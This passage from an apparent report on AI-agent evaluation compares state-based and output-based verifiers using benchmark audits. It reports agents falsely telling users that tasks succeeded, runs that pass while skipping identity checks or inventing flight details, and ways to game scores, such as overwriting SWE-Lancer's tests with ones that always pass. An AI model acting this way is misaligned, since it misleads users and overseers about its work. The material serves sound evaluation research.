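Zhuang and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, MettleBench, with 82 engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each assignment has an ordered list of acceptance criteria, and an executable check decides whether the final state meets each one. The run succeeds only if all the criteria hold at the end. Because the criteria depend on one another, work on one can break another that was already met. For example, an agent that moves a service to a new server might get the old clients working and then break them by upgrading a library. A check of the final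 state would catch this, whereas a check made halfway would have given credit for the clients.

The same list provides a measure of partial progress:

$$\rho = \frac{\ell}{n}$$

where ℓ is the number of criteria met before the first unmet one. If an assignment has five criteria and only the fourth fails, then ℓ = 3 and ρ = 60%, although four of the five hold. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments and averaged 81.4% progress. GLM-5.1 completed nearly as many, 59.8%, but averaged only 75.1%, because its failed runs stopped earlier. These figures are not comparable with ordinary success rates, since the agent could submit repeatedly and learned the first unmet criterion each time.

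Scoring partial progress helps a developer see where an agent gets stuck, but it is a poor substitute for the verdict in a task like Dana's, where a cancelled order without a refund may leave her worse off than before.

### The requested change, and nothing else

A full check verifies that the requested change is present and that everything else stayed as it was. Abrich calls these requirements the postcondition and the frame condition, terms from program specification. An extra copy of a requested record also violates the frame condition.

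The designs differ mainly in how they handle the frame condition, as three possible verifiers for the kettle order show. The first compares the whole database with a goal database. The second tests what changed in the database. It requires that order 1182 is the only existing record to change, that its status is now "cancelled", that the 55-dollar refund has appeared, and that any new refund matches it. The third is a short script that looks only for the cancelled order and a 55-dollar refund.

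| What the agent does | Whole database | Tests on differences | Short script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancels the kettle and refunds 55 dollars | pass | pass | pass |
| Cancels the kettle but issues no refund | fail | fail | fail |
| Does the task and also cancels the mugs | fail | fail | pass |
| Does the task but refunds 55 dollars twice | fail | pass | pass |
| Does the task but words the cancellation reason differently from the goal | fail | pass | pass |

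All three verifiers enforce the postcondition. Only the whole-database comparison catches both side effects, even if the author didn't foresee them. It is also the only one that rejects the harmless difference in the last row. An author can fix that by leaving the reason field out of the comparison, and can fix the fourth row for the tests on differences by adding a count of new refunds.

Simple verifiers often check only the postcondition. In a travel task described in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), the verifier checks that the reservation has the status "confirmed" and the right passenger. Both conditions would still hold if the agent had also booked the passenger on a second flight.

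Such side effects happen in practice. Abrich went through the runs that AppWorld's developers released in 2024 and found 249 in which an agent created a payment request. In 29 of them the agent sent the same request twice, and in 6 of those the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed AppWorld's tests, but 20 of them failed only for reasons other than the repeated request. A later section covers how often verifiers miss such errors.

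### How agents fail on Thinkingbox-Bench

In Thinkingbox-Bench, Li and colleagues check both that the agent made the required changes and that it made no others. After a run, their software compares the final database with a goal database by hash, then lists the differences field by field, including missing records, duplicates and changes to unrelated customers. As in the kettle example at the start, a run passes only if every check passes, so one unintended change fails it.

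For 477 of the 507 tasks, none of these checks covers the agent's final message. An agent that refunds 55 dollars and tells Dana to expect 60 would pass. Li and colleagues accept this because judging every message with a language model would make the verdicts less consistent. They use such a judge for the other 30 tasks, where the message can break a rule, for instance by revealing a hotel's confidential classification. Requiring certain phrases in the message, as τ-bench does, would easily catch some of the remaining errors, at least where the customer needs a specific number.

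The team also sorted the failed runs of 14 models into four groups. The shares below are averages over the models, and each example comes from a real run.

| Type of failure | Share of failed runs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool usage | 79.9% | An employee with read access to an admin panel asks for write access. The tool returns an error, but the agent tells him that it has updated his access. |
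| Wrong state update | 10.3% | A customer has already had two payment extensions in a year, the maximum. The agent grants a third. |
| Incomplete user resolution | 7.0% | A parcel is stuck with the carrier. The agent marks the support ticket as solved and ends with the fragment "In the meantime?" |
| No state-changing action | 2.9% | A customer asks about a missing parcel. The agent reports the ticket's status but does not put the ticket on hold, as the policy requires. |

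The 10.3% covers only failed runs that changed something incorrectly and fit none of the other three groups. Each run gets one label, and the team applied the labels in a fixed order, starting with tool errors from which the agent did not recover. The admin-panel run, for example, counts as a tool failure although it also left the database without the new access. The share of failed runs that left the database wrong is therefore higher than 10.3%. In a separate analysis of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, the final database differed from the goal in 98.95% of runs. At least one field had a wrong value in 77.61%, and 43.30% contained an extra, unintended change.

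The breakdown also does not measure how many of the failed runs would have passed a check of the agent's answer. The agent in the admin-panel run claimed success, so such a check might well have passed it. The agent in the stuck-parcel run broke off mid-sentence and would probably have failed. The labels describe what went wrong during the run, and runs with the same label can end with very different answers.

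Li and colleagues come closer to the question by testing weaker signals. Of the 79,853 failed runs, 84.86% ended cleanly, meaning the final message contained the completion marker and no question. In 80.88%, the agent had also called a tool that can change the database, and in 67.24%, the last tool result also contained no explicit errors. A developer who relied on these signals would therefore accept most of the failures. But the percentages don't estimate how an output-based check would perform, because none of the signals involves comparing the answer with a correct one, and an agent that wrongly refuses a request can also end cleanly.

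### Scoring the same runs both ways

A direct comparison would score each run twice, once by the agent's answer and once by the final state. Liang and colleagues tried something similar by rewriting their 40 tasks so that the agent described the changes in text instead of making them, then running two models on both versions. On the text versions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.78 to 66.71 out of 100, and Qwen3.5-Plus's rose from 59.74 to 64.57. The team concludes that checking only the output overestimates agents.

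The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The agents ran each version separately, so ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the gap. The text version is also easier, because an agent can describe a calendar entry without a working calendar tool. In 7 of the 80 comparisons, the score rose by an average of 77 points. The team attributes these cases to execution failures, so a few failed runs account for much of the difference.

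Advani comes closest to scoring the same runs by both the agent's answer and the state it left behind. The study uses 9,876 recorded runs by eight models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which adds a telecom domain. Each run already had a state-based verdict from the benchmark. Advani used regular expressions to classify the agent's last message in each of the 1,730 failed runs. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" counted as an admission of failure.

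The agent claimed success in 616 of the failed runs (35.6%). In 753 it either admitted that it had not finished or handed the customer over, and the other 361 were ambiguous. Advani checked 200 of these labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them. The state-based success rate across all runs was 82.5%. An evaluator who trusted the agents' claims would have reported 88.7%, assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of success.

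The share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% for the airline tasks and about 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecom tasks, in which the simulated user can also check the state. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work may keep the agent from claiming success. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since there is only one such domain and it differs from the others in other ways.

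Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where the agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret the agent's wording. The entry was "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had one. This figure is less informative about current agents because the models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and because Advani had to exclude two of the four agent designs, which wrote "success" whenever they finished.

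Both analyses test a very lenient output-based check that accepts whatever the agent claims. A check with a reference answer would catch some of the failures this one misses, such as when the agent quotes the wrong refund, but it would still miss runs where the agent quotes the right refund and never issues it. Advani also did not look for successful runs with wrong answers, so the study cannot show how often the two kinds of check disagree overall.

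Another possible substitute for database access is a language model that reads the whole conversation. Advani asked five models to tell false claims of success from true ones and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64. Giving it the task's full specification did not help. The judges tended to take a confident final message as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the conversations contained usable clues. All five judges are now old, and newer models may pick up more of these clues.

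## The case for checking the steps as well as the result

A run can end with the right database and the right answer even if the agent broke a rule along the way. In τ-bench, for example, an agent might file a return without the customer's confirmation. Yao and colleagues built some of the rules into the benchmark's tools, which give an error if, say, the agent uses a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules are left to the agent, such as how many bags an airline passenger has to pay for. If the agent gets the number of bags wrong, the verifier can find the mistake in the database, but the database doesn't show whether the customer confirmed a return.

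A step that doesn't show in the result still appears in the log of the run, which records every message, tool call and tool result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends logging the model's reasoning too, because an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them.

### What the final state leaves out

Suppose Dana's shop adds two rules: the agent must ask for a customer's postcode before opening an account, and it must not open other customers' accounts. Each of these four runs ends with the kettle cancelled, 55 dollars refunded and a correct message to Dana:

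- The agent opens the account without asking for the postcode, so anyone who knew Dana's email address could have cancelled her order.
- It reads the payment details of several other customers before it finds Dana's.
- It cancels the mugs, notices the mistake and reinstates them. By then the shop might have sold them to someone else.
- It cancels the kettle without asking which order Dana meant, and happens to guess right.

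Repeating the task would expose only the lucky guess. An agent that picks between two orders at random will cancel the mugs in about half its runs, but one that never asks for the postcode could pass every time.

The simulated user can also cause a run to pass by luck. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found τ-bench conversations in which the user confirmed an action in the same message that ended the conversation. The agent never got to carry out the action, but some of these runs still passed.

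### Required and forbidden events

One way to check the steps is to list events that must or must not happen. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, call these milestones and minefields. Their benchmark has 1,032 scenarios, many of them set on a simulated phone. In one, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off, and there are four milestones:

1. The cellular setting changes to "on".
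2. The agent looks up the right contact, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

The agent may try to send the message, get an error, turn on the service and try again, because extra steps cost nothing. For each milestone, the software computes a similarity between 0 and 1 to each turn of the conversation. It then looks for the matching of turns to milestones that respects the required order and has the highest average similarity, score₊. The final score is

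$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{+} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{score}_{-} = 0]$$

where score₋ is the same quantity for the minefields, and the last factor is 1 if the agent hit none of them and 0 otherwise. If three milestones match fully and the text of the message matches at 0.8, the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.95. Hitting a minefield reduces it to 0.

Minefields mostly test whether an agent recognises an impossible task. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool to get it, so any call to the tool that computes time differences must contain an invented time. GPT-4 made such a call and scored 0.

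An agent can also avoid minefields by doing very little, so a list of forbidden events has to come with a check that the agent did the work. On the impossible tasks, a small Mistral model averaged 76.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. On tasks that needed several tool calls, the Mistral model scored 9.5 and GPT-4o scored 80.1.

Lu and colleagues found milestones slow to write because the author must know the tools well and revise the list many times. They also left out mandatory confirmation and authentication, the steps that τ-bench's verifier misses.

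### Rules drawn from the agent's instructions

The agent's own instructions usually state such requirements. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn these instructions into rules. The rules cover the order of steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls, permitted arguments and the style of replies. Further model calls then check the record of each run against the rules, for about 2 cents per run.

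The team applied AgentPex to 424 runs on τ²-bench by three models that are now old. Of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score, 48 contained at least one violation. Across all of Claude's runs, 449 of the 723 violations were cases where it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which does the customer no obvious harm. In seven more serious violations, o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity. A count that gives both kinds equal weight is a poor measure of risk. Sharma and colleagues also warn that developers who get an alert for every small deviation will start ignoring the alerts.

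A short program can check some rules without a language model. In Dana's shop, it can go through the tool calls and fail any run in which a cancellation comes before the identity check. Confirmation is harder to check this way, because the program would have to determine whether "go on then" was a yes to this particular cancellation.

### Language models that read the whole record

Cao and colleagues gave that kind of decision to GPT-5. For each τ-bench run, the judge received the policy, the task's correct solution and the full transcript, and marked six requirements as met (1) or not met (0):

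- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It did what it said it had done.
- It reported data as the tools had returned them.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions or explained why it couldn't.

A run counts as a success only if it passes the benchmark's own check and meets all six:

$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_6$$

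Here U is the benchmark's verdict and I₁ to I₆ are the judge's marks. The stricter definition lowered every success rate.

| Agent | Shop, τ-bench's check | Shop, with the six requirements | Airline, τ-bench's check | Airline, with the six requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

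Cao and colleagues call a pass that breaks any of the six requirements a "corrupt success". Between 27% and 78% of passes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In the shop domain, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own check, but lower when a pass also had to meet all six requirements.

The team read all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. This is good evidence that most of the flagged violations were real, but it can't show how many the judge missed.

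In the airline domain, about 55% of Mistral's violations were false statements about the policy or the customer's data rather than faulty procedures. They included invented flight details and wrong refund calculations. In these runs, the agent left the database correct but misinformed the customer, and a search for a few required phrases would miss most such errors. Advani notes that corrupt successes don't overlap with the false claims of success described in the previous section, because those claims all come from runs that failed the benchmark's check.

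### Four constraints on an airline agent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a narrower set of rules as part of a wider study. They ran 15 models five times each on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks and had GPT-4o read the records. The judge looked for violations of four constraints:

- The agent makes no cancellation or other destructive change that the customer did not request or confirm.
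- It charges and refunds the correct amounts.
- It verifies the customer's identity properly.
- It does not bend the policy in response to emotional appeals, threats or false claims of authority.

For each violation, the judge had to quote evidence from the record and rate the severity. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the constraints much less often, and severe violations were rare.

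The team combined frequency and severity into a safety score:

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A violation's severity is 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in 20% of tasks and another commits a high-severity violation in 5%. Both score 0.95, although the second may be far more dangerous to deploy. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare but severe harm.

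The result about wrong amounts is weaker support for checking steps than it first appears. An incorrect refund normally ends up in the database, so a state-based check would fail the run anyway. The analysis also includes failed runs, so it doesn't show how many passing runs broke a constraint. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge, GPT-4o, may be unreliable. It is older than most of the models it judged.

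### Where errors enter long runs

When a run fails, a record of the agent's steps can show where it went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A check of the final state would find that the repository was missing, but not that the agent had asked the wrong person.

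The team studied 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together, mostly on GAIA and similar questions. Claude read each record in full and marked the earliest error that led to the failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, or at about step 9 of a 50-step run. In 42% of the runs, this error was an agent making the wrong decision despite having enough information, and in 26% it was an agent making something up.

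In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 60 of those, no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues suggest that an independent judge could use such evidence, but they did not rerun the agents with one.

These positions are approximate because a language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the team has not measured its agreement with human annotators using the same instructions. For 88 of the runs, people had previously marked the decisive mistake. Claude's answer was within one step of theirs in 59% of them, although the two questions differ, since an early error may become decisive only later. The sample contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often an agent makes an early error and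 still passes.

A simple text search of the raw logs produced a firmer result. In 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. An output-based check would have treated this answer as the agent's own.

### What step checks get wrong

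Checks on steps can penalise valid alternative routes, so Li and colleagues removed from Thinkingbox-Bench any task whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls. For example, if the user could give the phone number directly, an agent that asked for it would lose credit on ToolSandbox's second milestone for not searching the contacts.

AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task. In one run, a customer asked an airline agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two, but AgentPex marked it down for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. Looking them up again is a sensible precaution, but that step came from the predicted plan and not from the rules extracted from the airline's policy.

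Judges also make mistakes of their own. GPT-5 treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims in Cao and colleagues' study. Even a low error rate becomes a problem when there are many rules. AgentPex extracted 104 rules on replies and the order of steps for the airline agent. If a judge wrongly reported a violation of each rule 1% of the time, independently of the others, the share of flawless runs with at least one false alarm would be

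$$1 - 0.99^{104} \approx 65\%$$

Judges can also miss what is in the record. Advani found that five models did poorly at spotting false claims of success. Checking one specific rule at a time may be easier for a judge than deciding whether the whole run succeeded, but none of these studies compares the two on the same runs.

### When the steps should count

Li and colleagues' approach is right when every route to the correct result is acceptable. This is usually the case when an agent repairs a program in an isolated copy of the code, because the order in which it read the files doesn't matter. It is also the case for many research questions, but an agent with web access may find a benchmark's published answers, so evaluators should still read some of the records.

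An agent's steps should affect the verdict when they can cause harm even if the result is correct. This applies to identity checks, consent, access to private data and irreversible actions. Checks on the steps should come from written rules and otherwise leave the agent free to choose its route. For example, "Verify identity before any change" is a better rule than a list of six tool calls in a fixed order. Minor deviations, such as writing to the customer while calling a tool, are better reported separately from the success rate.

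Developers can also build some of these rules into the tools. If Dana's shop rejected every cancellation until the agent had entered the correct postcode, an agent that skipped the identity check could not cancel the kettle order, so the run would fail a state-based check.

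## How often each kind of check gives the wrong verdict

Output-based and state-based checks can both make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a failed run that the check marks as a pass, such as one in which Dana receives her refund twice. A false negative is a successful run that the check marks as a fail, such as one that reports the right refund in an unexpected format. How much these errors change a published score depends on how often the agent actually succeeds.

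### What wrong verdicts do to a success rate

Let p be the agent's true success rate, s the share of its successful runs that the verifier passes, and f the share of its failed runs that the verifier passes. A perfect verifier has s = 1 and f = 0. Out of N runs, pN succeed and the verifier passes s × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N fail and the verifier passes f × (1 − p)N of them. Adding the two numbers of passes and dividing by N gives

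$$\text{observed rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the shop's verifier passes 95% of successful runs and 20% of failed runs. An agent that truly succeeds half the time makes 1,000 runs. The verifier passes 475 of the 500 successful runs and 100 of the 500 failed ones, so the observed rate is 57.5%. Here is the same verifier with better and worse agents:

| True success rate | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed | Observed rate |
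| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 20% |
| 20% | 190 | 160 | 35% |
| 50% | 475 | 100 | 57.5% |
| 80% | 760 | 40 | 80% |
| 100% | 950 | 0 | 95% |

At 80%, the observed rate is correct only because 40 false positives offset 40 false negatives. An agent that never succeeds scores f, and one that always succeeds scores s. False negatives matter more as agents improve, because there are fewer failed runs to pass by mistake and more successful runs to reject.

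The errors also shrink the observed differences between agents. If s and f are the same for two agents, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f, which is 0.75 here, so a true lead of 20 points shows up as 15.

An evaluator who knew s and f could work backwards:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}$$

For the agent in the middle row, this gives (0.575 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 50%. But s and f depend on the agent as well as the verifier. For example, a verifier that fails to detect duplicate refunds doesn't affect the scores of agents that never issue them.

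More runs do not remove this error. As independent runs accumulate, the observed rate settles at 57.5%, not the true 50%. Chance might move it a point or two from 57.5% over 1,000 runs, but hardly at all over a million. If the verifier misses a second refund once, it will miss it every time. More runs also don't remove the error of a language model judge that errs at random. If it rejects 5% of correct answers by chance, s is 95% however many answers it marks.

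### The 2025 audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist for benchmark designers to ten popular open-source benchmarks, including GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. In seven benchmarks, the verdict could disagree with what the agent had achieved. In seven, some tasks had shortcuts or were impossible, so passing did not depend only on the ability under test. The team then ran experiments to measure the effect of some of these flaws.

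The best-known result concerns τ-bench. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these tasks and scored 38% overall, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Only 6% of the shop tasks have this flaw. The checks for a few other tasks search the agent's messages for text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes them.

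An agent that never answers the customer never really succeeds, so its f is 38%. It is probably much lower for agents that attempt the tasks, because many of their failures involve a wrong change to the database, which the verifier catches. Still, the baseline for an airline score should be 38% rather than zero, so an agent that scores 50% is only 12 points above one that does nothing.

On WebArena, the flaws were on the output-based side. The required-phrase search and the lenient judge described earlier inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

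OSWorld's errors instead lowered agents' scores. Some of its browser tasks use live websites, and the evaluation scripts look for particular elements on the pages. By 2025 the sites had changed their layouts, addresses and functions, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points in that section. That is the most any agent could have lost, since 13 of 46 is 28%. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the 13 broken ones could lower a score by at most 3.5 points.

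A state-based check can also rely on the wrong evidence. CVE-Bench has agents attack websites, and one attack sends the database a SLEEP command to make it pause. The verifier searched the database log for the word SLEEP, which also appeared when the database had not executed the command. This flaw alone inflated performance by 32.5%. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any work.

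Zhu and colleagues chose prominent benchmarks and looked for weaknesses, sometimes with agents designed to exploit them. Their results show that serious flaws were common in well-known benchmarks in 2025, but not how often an ordinary run got the wrong verdict.

### Errors in the tasks themselves

A verifier can work as designed and still give the wrong verdict because the task's author made a mistake. Princeton's page on the τ-bench airline tasks lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Some have an incorrect reference answer or contradict the airline's policy. Others have ambiguous descriptions or refer to past dates, which makes the requested action impossible.

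*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of the benchmark that the page refers readers to, compared the steps of successful and failed runs, separating actions that change the database from those that only read it. On the airline tasks, each additional deviation in a database-changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92%, which would lower a 50% chance of success to about 7%. Because success is so sensitive to these actions, an error in the reference solution can make a correct agent fail. If the reference solution books the wrong flight, an agent that books the right one ends with a different database and is marked wrong.

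The count covers all 50 tasks, so it has no sampling error. But it counts faulty tasks, which don't always produce wrong verdicts. An ambiguous request, for example, may produce one only when the agent picks the less common reading. The faults can raise or lower a score, so the 24 faulty tasks don't show whether published airline results are too high or too low.

### Errors planted in correct runs

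Abrich tested verifiers with mutation testing, a method from software engineering. He started with a benchmark's own correct solution, introduced one error, ran the edited version and checked whether the verifier detected the error. Some edits left out a write, changed a value or made the solution claim success without doing anything. Others kept all the requested work but added an extra change. Before the verifier ran, a separate check read the application's records to find out what the edit had done, because some edits are harmless.

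For AppWorld, Abrich used 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. The verifier rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. In another 48 runs, the test software repeated the agent's last write, and the verifier passed 39 of these runs. In 33 of the 39, the repeated call added no further write, so there may have been nothing to reject. The other 6 were confirmed false positives. Three came from the dinner task described earlier, where a coworker receives the same payment request twice, and three from a task where the same song ends up in a music queue twice.

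WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items on ServiceNow, a platform for managing office work. Its verifier rejected 84 of 93 runs with missing or wrong work. The other 9 were harmless because the field Abrich had left out already contained the right value by default. But when he filled in a field the task had not mentioned, the verifier passed all 36 runs.

WorkArena has a safeguard against this. A script on the page sets a flag when someone changes a field outside the task, and the verifier fails the run if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. In the 36 runs, Abrich called the verifier only once, after submission, which was too late to find the flag.

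The software that runs WorkArena normally calls the verifier after every step. Abrich repeated the test that way on 12 fields, and the result depended on the type of field and the order of the steps:

- When the extra field came first, the verifier caught all 12.
- When it came last, the verifier caught the 4 drop-down menus but passed the 8 text fields and links to other records.

This probably happens because a text field registers a change only when the cursor leaves it. If the agent fills in that field last, the change registers when the agent clicks the submit button. The figure of 36 out of 36 therefore applies to agents that fill in the last field and submit in a single step, and overstates the problem for agents that take one action at a time.

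None of these counts is an error rate. Abrich read the verifiers' code before writing the edits, so he knew where a weakness was likely. Variants of a template nearly always get the same verdict, so the 6 duplicates on AppWorld are closer to two observations than to six. On WorkArena, only 36 of the 84 planned comparisons could be completed, and they cover 12 fields on two forms.

The duplicate loophole produced no undeserved passes in the released AppWorld runs described earlier, because every run that repeated a payment request failed the tests anyway. But those runs came from 2024 agents working on different tasks from the ones with the loophole.

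According to Abrich's summary, Sun (2026) altered correct final states from τ²-bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld. The verifiers rejected 100 of the 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all unrequested changes in ToolSandbox. Like the planted errors, these results suggest that state-based verifiers are good at detecting missing changes but less reliable at detecting extra ones.

### Near misses on six benchmarks

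Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report the broadest of the late-2026 audits in *Veritas*, which presents a system that writes verifiers automatically. To measure the system's quality, they needed official verdicts they could trust, so they tested the official verifiers first. They audited six benchmarks and used four of them for the main comparison.

The tests used attempts whose correct verdict was known in advance. The reference solution should pass, and so should a harmless variation, such as an extra lookup. An agent that does nothing should fail, as should a near miss with one step missing or one value slightly off. Not every benchmark got every type of test.

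| Benchmark | What marks the run | Tasks with a confirmed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | Database comparison, with required actions or phrases on some tasks | 57 of 146 accept a near miss or an unchanged database |
| Agents' Last Exam | A separate program for each task | 27 of 82 accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE | Tests on the agent's code | 36 of 106 give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed |
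| MCP-Atlas | A language model judge that reads the answer | 72 of 500 get different verdicts on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests on the final files | 6 of 33 accept a defective result |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Tests on the final files | 3 of 39 accept a defective result |

The τ²-bench errors were all lenient, and no task rejected a harmless variation. On 33 tasks, the verifier rejected a do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near miss. It caught an average of only 53% of the near misses per task in this group. On the other 24, all from the airline domain, the reference solution does not change the database. The do-nothing agent got full marks on 23 of them, so τ²-bench still had the flaw that Zhu and colleagues reported in its predecessor in 2025.

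Some verifiers in Agents' Last Exam check very little of the result. One marks a data-processing task by comparing five totals, without checking which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another accepts a survival analysis, a statistical study of how long patients live, even when random numbers have replaced the survival times. The count of 27 faulty tasks includes only those where the team demonstrated an error by running a counterexample. The count would rise to 62 if it included errors they found only by reading the code.

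MCP-Atlas is the only one of the six that relies on a judge to read the agent's answer. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. An ordinary numeric comparison would have applied the limit consistently. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge the same input twice at temperature 0, it changed its verdict on 14% of the tasks.

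These figures describe tasks, not runs. One wrong verdict on a constructed attempt is enough to put a task in the table, even if no agent would produce that attempt, so a developer can't conclude that 39% of passes on τ²-bench are undeserved. The rows don't rank the benchmarks either, because the tests differed. For Agents' Last Exam, a language model read each verifier's code and designed attempts to defeat it, while Terminal-Bench was tested only with generic damage such as truncated files, which is less likely to expose a weakness. Half of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks also dropped out before the test, mostly because the reference solution failed or gave no verdict on the team's computers.

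### Successful runs marked as failures

Finding false negatives in the work of real agents requires reviewing their failed runs. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, human reviewers checked GPT-5.5's failed runs on 165 WebArena tasks. The agent attempted the tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on how to use the sites. The reviewers overturned a failure only if the site's records, the screenshots or the agent's final answer showed that it had met the request, and they did not count the agent's own claim to have finished as evidence.

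| Setting | Passed by the verifier | Successful after review | Share of successes the verifier had passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 84% |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 80% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 75% |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 81% |

The review raised the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The increase typically came from runs that gave a correct answer in the wrong format, made a successful change that the verifier's rule missed, or reached a correct result but then took an unsuitable closing action.

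The last column estimates s. The estimate differs between settings for the same model on the same tasks, which affects comparisons between those settings. According to the verifier, the agent without guidance completed 49 tasks with 15 steps and 43 with 25. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent advantage of 15 steps came from the verifier's errors.

The reviewers did not check the runs that had passed, so the study gives no estimate of f. If some of those passes were undeserved, the corrected success rates and the values of s in the table are too high. WebArena uses both kinds of check, so the totals combine the errors of both.

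Abrich cites a broader sample by Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), who examined 150 fail verdicts from five benchmarks for web and desktop agents, including WebArena, WorkArena and OSWorld, and found that 15.3% were wrong. In the WebArena-Lite review, 47 of 468 fail verdicts (10%) were wrong. These two audits come closest to measuring how common errors are, because they start from verdicts on actual runs. Both figures are shares of fail verdicts, so their effect on an agent's score depends on how many of its runs are marked as failures. If an agent is marked as failing 40% of its runs and 15.3% of those verdicts are wrong, its score is about 6 points too low, before counting any false positives.

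There is less evidence on real passes, and it is less consistent. Gao and Zhou (2026), also cited by Abrich, compared AppWorld runs with the recorded evidence and found nothing to contradict any of 220 successes. An anonymous team graded runs more often and reclassified 17 of 142 published AppWorld successes as failures. Neither study looked for changes outside the task, where the planted errors went undetected.

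### Comparing the two kinds of check

No audit has scored the same runs with both kinds of check and compared each with careful human verdicts, so it is unknown which kind has the lower error rate overall. Output-based checks mostly misjudge answers because of their wording, while state-based checks can overlook extra changes, rely on outdated page elements or compare the result with a faulty reference.

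The evidence favours checking the state when a task changes something. The planted errors included runs where the agent claimed success but wrote nothing, and neither AppWorld's nor WorkArena's verifier passed any that were actually incomplete. An output-based check might have accepted such a claim.

When the agent should refuse, checking only the state is the weaker choice, because refusing and doing nothing leave the same database. In τ²-bench, 24 airline tasks have a reference solution that leaves the database unchanged, and the do-nothing agent got full marks on 23 of them. The other task is the only one that also requires the agent to give the customer certain information.

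### Repairing the verifiers

Some tests can be repaired with a small change. Abrich supplemented the count of new payment requests described earlier with a similar count of new songs in the queue. The new tests rejected all 6 duplicates and still passed the 6 correct runs. They also passed all 13 earlier runs by real agents that the original tests had accepted. In one of those 13, the agent had started playing music without being asked. The original tests missed this, and so did the new ones, because each added count catches only the error it was written for.

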